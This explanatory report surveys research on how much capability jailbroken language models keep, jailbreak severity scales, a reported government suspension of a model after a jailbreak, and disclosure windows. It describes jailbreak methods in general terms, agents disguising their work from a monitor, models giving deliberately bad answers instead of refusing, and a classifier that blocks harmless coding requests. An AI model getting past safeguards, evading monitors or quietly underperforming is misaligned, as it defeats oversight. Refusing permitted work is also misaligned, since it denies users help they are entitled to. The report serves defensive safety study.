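Nikolić and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons, 1,000 grade-school maths problems, and a set of competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty.

They made the models refuse in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic. They also retrained the two smaller Llama models on examples of refusals. For Claude, they relied on Anthropic's safety training and reworded harmless maths problems to sound dangerous. For example, a question about counting everyday objects became one about counting bombs. Strange wording can confuse a model, so they also made a harmless version of these problems about unicorns and magic potions,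 and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version. Without a jailbreak, refusal rates on the maths problems ranged from about 70% to over 99%, depending on the model and the method.

They then applied eight jailbreaks. On Llama 70B, the most damaging one removed 91% of the model's accuracy on grade-school maths, and the largest loss in the study was 92%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. The losses came from the jailbreaks, not from making the models refuse maths. One baseline attack fully restored the 70B model's original accuracy, so the refusal instruction hadn't damaged the model. Retraining a small Llama model to refuse maths also left its scores on humanities and social science questions essentially unchanged.

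A jailbreak's success rate poorly predicted its tax, meaning how much accuracy the model lost. The researchers saw no clear correlation between the two with standing instructions, and only a weak one with retrained models. Two jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the problems, even though jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. Someone who chose an attack by success rate alone could easily get one that makes the model much worse at the task.

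Souly and colleagues had found a different pattern a year earlier. They sent harmful requests through their 37 jailbreaks to a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and sent harmless exam questions through the same jailbreaks to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best avoided refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. However, they measured refusals by searching for refusal phrases. A jailbreak that turns a model's answers into gibberish avoids those phrases and also lowers the model's scores, so the method may have produced part of the correlation.

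Nikolić and colleagues also expected that jailbreaks might reduce accuracy more on harder problems, but they found no such pattern. Under the worst jailbreak, the 70B model lost over 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems and even more on grade-school maths.

Their result on model size drew the most attention in later work. For most jailbreaks, the tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama as on the smaller ones, and the researchers concluded that more capable models do not have a lower jailbreak tax. If that were true in general, a vendor could expect jailbreaks to degrade its future models' answers too.

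### Anthropic's 2026 study: smaller losses in stronger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards through its bug bounty or at the British and American government institutes. The rest came from academic papers.

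The team used five multiple-choice biology tests, which ranged from recalling facts to planning laboratory work. The questions were harmless, and the models had not been trained to refuse them. For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions, such as requesting an explanation before the answer, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak. An attacker would also try several approaches, so testing only one wording would understate what the attacker can get.

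The study measured relative degradation, which is 1 minus the ratio of jailbroken accuracy to normal accuracy. The jailbreak tax is calculated the same way but leaves out questions the model failed to answer, while relative degradation counts every question. The table shows losses calculated from the study's accuracy figures. WMDP mostly tests recall, GPQA Diamond requires the most reasoning, and CloningScenarios is about planning experiments that copy and combine pieces of DNA.

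| Model | Mean loss, all five tests | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 33% | 39% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 14% | 27% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 2% | 6% | 25% |

The mean capability loss falls at every step from the weakest model to the strongest. Letting Opus 4.6 think for as long as possible reduced its loss by another third.

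The 7.7% in the last row comes mostly from one test, CloningScenarios, where Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost about a quarter of its accuracy. It lost an average of only 3.5% on the other four tests. With the extra thinking, jailbroken accuracy on CloningScenarios rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, but normal accuracy rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the loss grew. CloningScenarios appears to have only 33 questions (all the normal scores are multiples of 1/33), so a single question is worth three percentage points.

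The relative loss can therefore grow even as the jailbroken model becomes more useful to an attacker, because its usefulness depends on the accuracy that remains. On all five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

Stronger models probably lose less capability because they understand complicated jailbreaks better. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text of the request, so the model had to recover the question before answering. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that success at recovering the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Haiku 4.5 failed to read some disguised questions that Opus 4.5 could read. Jailbreaks without a disguise noticeably reduced Haiku 4.5's performance but usually reduced the stronger models' performance by less than 10%.

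The averages also don't show how much jailbreaks differ. Most barely lowered the most capable configuration's scores on four of the five tests, while a few still lowered every model's scores substantially. An attacker has no reason to use an average jailbreak, and the strongest automated attack in the study reduced the most capable configuration's performance by only about 2%.

### Which tasks suffer most

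Zhu and colleagues compared the tests by measuring how much models without a jailbreak improved when they reasoned before answering. The gain was about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond across all models.

The three other tests fit this pattern fairly well for the stronger models. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between the benefit of reasoning and the loss under jailbreaks was 0.90. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every test, presumably because it often failed to understand the question. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive, because there are just five tests and they differ in subject and length.

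This doesn't necessarily contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found no increase with difficulty. Even their easiest maths problems required several steps of reasoning, so they were comparing harder with easier reasoning, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning with recall.

A jailbreak that interferes with reasoning should do even more damage when the model works as an agent, taking many actions by itself to finish a task. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on an internal set of 30 biology research tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered that score by between 1.7% and 75.6%. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests.

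The 40% could be too high or too low. The agents were supposed to disguise their work throughout, but on average they did so in only 28–77% of their turns, depending on the jailbreak, and a real monitor would have seen the rest. A more consistent disguise might have reduced accuracy further. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might adapt them better. Nikolić and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark for agents, AgentHarm, showed little loss of ability, though with only one jailbreak.

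### Why the studies disagree about larger models

The models in the two studies hardly overlap in capability. Both studies used biology questions from WMDP. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on them without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in Anthropic's study, scored 82.2%. The researchers asked the questions somewhat differently, so the comparison is only approximate. But the jailbreak tax may remain large in models up to about Haiku 4.5's level and shrink only in more capable ones, so both results could be correct.

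The two studies also used different jailbreaks. In the 2025 study, the largest losses came from attacks that substantially reworded the request. Rewording can remove information the model needs, which even a more capable model can't recover. Nikolić and colleagues told the system that did the rewording to leave the question itself alone, but this may not always have worked. The jailbreaks in Anthropic's study kept the original question intact, even if they disguised it. A model that could decipher the disguised question had all the information it needed, so greater capability helped.

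Prompting probably also favoured the stronger models in the later study. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using one fixed prompting method would have understated the remaining accuracy by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 most often did best with the plain question, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking gained more from instructions that split the work into stages. The 2025 study did not search for the best prompting method in this way, which could have hidden part of a larger model's advantage.

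The measured loss also depends on how a formula treats unanswered questions. For example, a weak model and a strong one might both score 90% without a jailbreak. Under the jailbreak, the weak model might answer only 60% of the questions and the strong model all of them, with each getting 80% of its answers right. Nikolić and colleagues' formula counts only answered questions, so both models have a tax of 11%. Zhu and colleagues' formula counts all questions, so the weak model scores only 48% and has lost 47% of its accuracy, while the strong model has still lost 11%. Only the second formula would show that the more capable model keeps much more of its accuracy.

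Neither study reports enough to say how much each of these differences contributed. Running the 2025 attacks on newer models, with several ways of asking and both formulas, would answer most of the question.

### How small losses add up

A 7.7% loss is minor for a single question, but it compounds over a project with many steps. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the project is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%. A relative loss of 7.7% lowers the success rate of each step to about 90% and the chance of completing the project to about 37%. With the 2% loss from the strongest automated attack, the chance would be 67%. With Haiku 4.5's average loss of 33.1%, it would be under 2%.

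The same arithmetic might explain why the agents did much worse than the models that answered single questions. A 5% loss at each of ten steps compounds to a 40% loss over the whole task.

Retries change the result, as they did for the fifty-step attack in the previous section. If the attacker can recognise a wrong answer and retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 37% to about 91%. That is higher than the 82% the model achieves without a jailbreak and with only one try per step.

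A small loss of accuracy therefore gives more protection when an attacker can't easily check the model's work. An attacker who wants working code can run it and catch many mistakes within seconds. A laboratory procedure may take weeks to fail, and the attacker may not find out which step was wrong. That would make lost accuracy a bigger obstacle in biology than in cybersecurity, though neither study tested this.

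### Can a vendor count on the loss?

Before releasing a powerful model, a vendor may write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on the assumption that jailbreaks make the model meaningfully worse. They also advise against lowering an estimate of uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from the jailbroken model, unless someone has tested the specific model, jailbreak and task.

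The best argument against this advice is their own agent test, which found an average loss of 40% on long tasks. Serious attacks take many steps, so a vendor that ignores this loss may overestimate the danger and block more harmless requests than necessary. But a vendor can't choose which jailbreak an attacker will use, and one of the nine in the same test caused a loss of only 1.7%. To count lost capability as protection, a vendor has to show that every jailbreak likely to get past its classifiers causes a large loss, not just that the average loss is large.

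Zhu and colleagues measured the capability lost under all 28 jailbreaks, though most did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The losses under those that failed show which kinds of attack leave a capable model's abilities mostly intact, but they aren't the losses an attacker would face today.

Tests on harmless questions may also understate how much capability a jailbroken model loses. A model that does its best on a biology exam might still give a deliberately bad answer to a harmful request instead of refusing, like the models whose dishonest answers Wu and colleagues collected. Those models picked dishonesty from a set of options in an experiment, so it is unclear how often this happens under a real jailbreak. The 2025 study comes a little closer to the real situation, because a jailbreak at least had to overcome a refusal.

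All five models in the 2026 study came from Anthropic, which also ran the tests. The result is unflattering to the company because it removes a reason to feel safe about its models, but it also strengthens the case for classifiers, in which Anthropic has invested heavily. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other vendors' models and encourage others to check. Outsiders can't repeat the work exactly, because the team withheld the full jailbreaks to prevent misuse and the agent tasks are internal. Nikolić and colleagues, who published their benchmark, suggest that vendors give researchers access to models without safety training, so that researchers can measure the loss of capability on tasks that are actually harmful.

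No direct replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but there is some indirect support. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Smaller models were sometimes harder to jailbreak because they couldn't follow complicated instructions and gave off-topic or incoherent answers. Larger models followed the same instructions better. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation, although *JailMeter* measured success rates, not loss of accuracy. OpenAI's report that AISI's jailbreaks seemed to leave GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities intact adds indirect support from another vendor's model, but it didn't include accuracy figures.

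Even with these limits, Zhu and colleagues' advice is sound. The claim that jailbreaks worsen a model's answers needs evidence for each new model, and the 2025 results aren't evidence about models much stronger than the ones tested. The 2026 results will also go out of date, since the study stops at Opus 4.6 and does not cover Fable 5.

A researcher who has found a jailbreak can gather some of this evidence without generating anything dangerous. Hanna could send Corvane's model a few hundred harmless science questions, with and without her jailbreak, and include both scores in her report. If the scores are close, Corvane has little reason to dismiss the jailbreak as producing only nonsense.

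## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

Corvane could work out from Hanna's two test scores how much of the model's ability survives her jailbreak. Corvane would still need to know whether the answers give an attacker anything they couldn't get elsewhere. If a free model answers the same requests equally well without a jailbreak, Hanna's jailbreak adds little danger, even if it works every time and doesn't reduce accuracy.

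According to Anthropic, AI companies still had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is in June 2026. That month, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

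### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale, CJS for short, has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and the other four rise from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

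An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single software vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
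| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much cybersecurity knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could give cybersecurity experts something new and still require a patient specialist in language models to operate it.

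Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists fifty possible flaws in a program and only three are real. The attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the three, which is what the model was supposed to provide.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets an initial level. Anthropic may raise this level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks. It might also raise the level because of a single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. Without this option, a narrow, secret jailbreak that is hard to use could be rated too low, since it scores low on three axes even if the one thing it produces is disastrous.

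A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Without this rule, those axes could raise a harmless jailbreak's rating. For example, a famous prompt that anyone can use might get a model to explain dozens of textbook attacks. It would score highly for breadth, ease and discoverability, even though the attacker could have found the same information in a textbook. Those three axes describe how widely and quickly a new capability could spread, so they matter only if there is a new capability.

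*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples that Anthropic published for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an example of SQL injection (a common attack on databases) taken from ordinary tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic plans to use the grades to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

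### How the grade changes over time

Three of Anthropic's examples involve Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of the examples, a jailbreak lets a model discover it that same month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. In the third, a jailbreak lets a present-day model find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three, but the attacker's other tools have improved.

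A severity grade therefore needs a date. The grade will usually fall as other tools become as capable, but it can also rise. If a vendor puts a much stronger model behind the same safeguards and an old CJS-0 jailbreak still works, that jailbreak may now give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. This is a good reason to fix even jailbreaks that currently score zero.

The grade also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose the same jailbreak works on three vendors' leading models, and nothing else can do what those models do. If each vendor counts the other two jailbroken models as existing tools, all three can report a capability gain of zero, even though the jailbreak has given attackers a new capability. To avoid this, vendors would have to compare a jailbroken model only with tools that attackers can use without the same jailbreak.

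### Why a jailbreak can keep all of a model's capability and give no uplift

The jailbreak tax compares a jailbroken model with the same model before the jailbreak, while uplift compares it with whatever else the attacker could use. A jailbreak can therefore be severe by one measure and mild by the other.

Suppose a tester asks two models to find 100 software flaws, and the best tool anyone can already download finds 40 of them.

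| | Flaws found normally | Flaws found under a jailbreak | Capability lost | Compared with the existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 | 0% | The same number |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 25% | 20 more |

The jailbreak of Model B removes a quarter of its model's ability, but it is much more dangerous than the jailbreak of Model A, which preserves all of its model's ability and seems to give the attacker nothing useful.

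Comparing only totals can hide uplift, though. If the 40 flaws Model A finds include five that the existing tool misses, those five are uplift. Anthropic applies this flaw-by-flaw test to ordinary use of Fable 5, where it treats flaw-finding as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws.

Retained capability still limits uplift, because a jailbreak can't get more out of a model than the model can do. If a model is far ahead of every other tool, almost any capability that survives a jailbreak is uplift. Fable 5 has the same underlying system as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that released all of that ability would be very serious.

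0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using a formula described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The formula doesn't measure uplift. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and another 15% on the share of tested models affected. The remaining 60% depends on the range of subjects and the danger of the answers. Working on more vendors' models therefore raises a jailbreak's score, but it could lower the grade on Anthropic's scale if it meant that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for judging what an attacker gains.

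### What the four axes leave out

Twenty years of experience with CVSS suggest problems that a severity scale for jailbreaks will face. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, welcomes Anthropic's four criteria but warns against using a severity score alone to decide what to fix. CVSS scores don't show whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The essay reports that CISA therefore replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that accounts for such circumstances.

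Resilient Cyber would add similar context for jailbreaks, including which systems and data the model can reach and what it can do without supervision. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. This context matters most when an outsider hijacks a model that someone else has deployed, and less for the misuse that Anthropic's scale covers, in which attackers use their own account and want the model's knowledge. A company that runs AI agents would therefore have to make its own assessment in addition to the vendor's grade. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this step, as happened with CVSS.

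### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. The US government, AISI and private organisations had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards before launch. According to Anthropic, that work took thousands of hours in total and produced no universal jailbreak.

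Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past the safeguards. Their technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first.

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share its report. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon would not discuss the calls and said only that governments commonly ask it for advice on security risks. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns about the most capable models, not just Anthropic's.

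On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

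On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence about variations on it. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests by mistake, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

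### Did the jailbreak give attackers anything new?

Anthropic says no, mainly based on its own tests. After the suspension, it checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the exploit, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

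If these results are right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. But they cover only what Amazon's researchers got from the model. With the same technique, it might find more difficult flaws in other code. To rule this out, someone would have to try the technique on code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test. In its first statement, it also called the vulnerabilities simple and "previously known". Known flaws are an easy test for the weaker models, whose training data may have included them.

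On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified flaws. On 30 June it disclosed the exploit code as well, but still wrote that the jailbreak "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of work that Fable 5 should block, so the jailbreak got past the safeguards, even though it gave an attacker no uplift over Haiku 4.5. A vendor that calls a jailbreak minor therefore has to state whether it is judging by what the safeguards were meant to block or by uplift.

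The 99% figure for the new classifier also comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, independently verified it. Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### The government's position

Most of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios. Some said that Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of the Mythos model that threaten national security. An administration official said that the government doesn't consider other models a national security threat because none surpasses the bar that Mythos set. The official added that models at or above that bar would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure its own national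 security systems were ready.

A person familiar with the government's thinking also criticised Anthropic's response. They said that the company was overconfident and dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

These remarks suggest that the two sides were judging different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with the output of other models, while the officials seem to have considered what the model could do without its safeguards. If the underlying model is uniquely dangerous, even a small breach is a reason to worry about the safeguards.

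One narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a safeguard is failing, though that concern is reasonable. Fable 5's safety margin covered so many harmless requests that some users were bound to get past its edge. Anthropic also argued that every vendor's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model that has one would essentially stop new releases of the most capable models.

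The return of Fable 5 doesn't show which side was right, because by then Anthropic had a new classifier and had made further commitments to the government. It had promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

### What independent experts thought

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. In her view, the researchers had found vulnerabilities by using the model as intended, asking it what defenders normally ask.

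The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected reactions on his blog, where he quotes an article reporting that Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. He also quotes an argument that no one can remove this capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The new classifier's additional false alarms fit that argument. Willison thought that non-technical decision-makers had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" are uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that can help secure code.

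In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. It relied on Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same.

Moussouris's opinion carries the most weight because she had read the report and had no financial reason to defend Anthropic. It supports the claim that the reported results gave attackers little or nothing new. But she was commenting on the report's contents, and neither she nor the other commentators describe testing what else the technique could do.

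### Should vendors grade their own failures?

Anthropic's scale didn't exist when the government had to decide about Fable 5. Even if it had, the grade would have depended almost entirely on capability gain, and the company whose product was at stake ran the tests that measured that gain.

Barton-Cooper, who ran the test on 23 models, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, object to this arrangement in their article for AI Frontiers. They point out that vendors often grade jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders can't see. The rubrics also differ, so one company may barely react to a finding that another would put in its top category. Vendors also have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Gleave says that even when FAR.AI, which tests models for many vendors before release, reports its findings, companies listen but dispute their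 severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the question, because Barton-Cooper has reported a jailbreak and Gleave's organisation is paid to find them. People who report jailbreaks can also have reasons to exaggerate, especially if a bounty or their reputation depends on the grade. But that is another reason for someone other than the two interested parties to decide.

Anthropic's floor rule prevents a vendor from lowering the grade after adding up the scores, but the vendor can still choose low scores to begin with. A zero for capability gain makes every other score irrelevant.

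AI Frontiers proposes that vendors publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to work out whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The vendor could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish statistics on how often it did so. A company that regularly graded too low would then damage its reputation. The longer-term proposal is for an independent organisation to receive reports and grade them by one standard for all vendors.

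A public rubric would have settled only part of the dispute over Fable 5. It could have established in advance whether a grade depends on the type of request or on uplift. The parties would still have disagreed about what the technique could do, and outsiders couldn't check because Amazon's report was confidential. In biology, attackers might also learn from a very detailed rubric which kinds of help are most valuable, so vendors may have to limit the full version to vetted reviewers.

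### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Since Anthropic published its draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released version 1.0 of a shared rubric, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework also covers cybersecurity. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it aims to provide a common method for measuring severity that helps developers see which weaknesses need attention. Anthropic's own scale is still labelled an early draft.

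Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents strikingly similar, though it could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the new one. The Forum uses nearly the same four criteria but scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. The combined rating ranges from low to critical.

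Capability gain is again the most important criterion, and it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. Anthropic's draft sets a minimum for the total but caps it only when the gain is zero. According to the Forum, a zero means that vendors should handle the jailbreak through their usual policies, not that it is harmless. For example, a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic scores zero if it does no better than services criminals can already buy.

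The top scores are easier to reach than they may sound. A jailbreak gets the top score of 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, on two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. OpenAI's and FAR.AI's definitions of a universal jailbreak require much more. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model without safeguards. This score measures retained capability, and indicates uplift only if the model is better than what attackers already have.

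The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. A common standard could make grades more consistent between companies, addressing one of AI Frontiers' complaints, but it would not make the grades independent. As Resilient Cyber argued about Anthropic's draft, people will have trouble trusting a scale owned by the companies it applies to. The essay recommends a body such as OWASP instead, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The essay's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the project also includes people from government agencies and universities.

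Whoever owns the scale, an independent reviewer would need the rubric, the jailbreak itself, access to the affected model and a current set of other tools for comparison to check a grade. With these, a reviewer in June could have run Amazon's technique on harder code to see whether Fable 5 produced anything that weaker models could not.

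## How do 90-day disclosure windows work, and do they suit jailbreaks?

A vendor needs time to grade a jailbreak and then fix it. The disclosure window is how long the finder keeps quiet while the vendor does this. In software security the best-known window is 90 days, largely because Google has enforced it since 2014. Google is now cutting its window to 30 days. Jailbreaks have no standard window, and one chosen for software patches may not suit them.

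### From five days to 90

RFPolicy, one of the first written disclosure policies, dates from 2000. Its author, a hacker and security consultant known as Rain Forest Puppy, gave vendors five working days to answer the person who had reported a flaw. Under the policy, the finder should publish if the vendor didn't answer or broke off contact. The finder should wait if the vendor stayed in touch and gave good reasons for a delay, so a repair could take much longer than five days.

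Later that year CERT/CC, which had previously waited for vendors to finish, set a deadline for the repair itself. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days as the default. Its staff may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the flaw is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any deadline as a starting point for negotiation.

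In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when to publish flaws. According to Google Project Zero (2019), vendors took over six months to fix many flaws under that arrangement and never fixed others. The new team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. It reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 to Microsoft on 30 September 2014, and published it on 29 December because Microsoft hadn't fixed it.

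Two months later, Google (2015) began extending the deadline for vendors that had scheduled a patch for a specific day within the two weeks after it, giving them until that day. In one earlier case, a vendor's monthly update had been due two days after the deadline.

Google says it chose its timeframes to be ambitious but achievable for software vendors. The 90-day figure depends on Google's judgement of how fast companies can write, test and ship patches. Google did not calculate it as the deadline that minimises total harm.

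### A flaw reported on 1 March

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the rules the team followed from 2021 to November 2026. If a researcher using these rules reports a software flaw on 1 March, the deadline is 90 days later, on 30 May. If the vendor hasn't shipped a fix by then, the researcher publishes the technical details that day. If the vendor ships a fix on 20 May, users get 30 days to install it, and the researcher publishes on 19 June.

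If the vendor missed 30 May but promised a fix by 13 June, Google could agree to wait, and the details would appear on 29 June. The extra two weeks came out of the 30 days users had to install the fix, so a vendor that took the full extension left them only 16.

Google used a shorter deadline if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The vendor had seven days, until 8 March in this example, with a possible three-day extension. If the vendor fixed the flaw in time, users still got their 30 days.

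The separate period for users came out of a failed experiment. In 2020 Google tried publishing on day 90 regardless of when the vendor fixed the flaw, hoping vendors would ship patches early to give their customers time to install them. Willis (2021), writing for Project Zero, reported no significant change in how fast vendors worked. Vendors also kept complaining that details might come out before most users had the patch.

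Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, which names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). In the example, the notice would appear around 8 March. Willis wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may have fixed a driver before the companies that use the chip have added the fix to their own products. Project Zero's public list of these notices, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

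### Why Google is moving to 30 days

On 13 November 2026 Google dropped the 30 days for users. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes the new policy, called Full X, under which the team publishes X days after the report whatever the vendor has done. X is 90 now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Leaving weekends aside, the different rules would give these publication dates for a flaw reported on 1 March:

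| Rule | If the vendor never fixes the flaw | If the vendor ships a fix on 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 to November 2026 | 30 May | 19 June |
| Google, current 90-day rule | 30 May | 30 May |
| CERT/CC, 45-day default | 15 April | 15 April |
| Google, 60-day rule from February 2027 | 30 April | 30 April |
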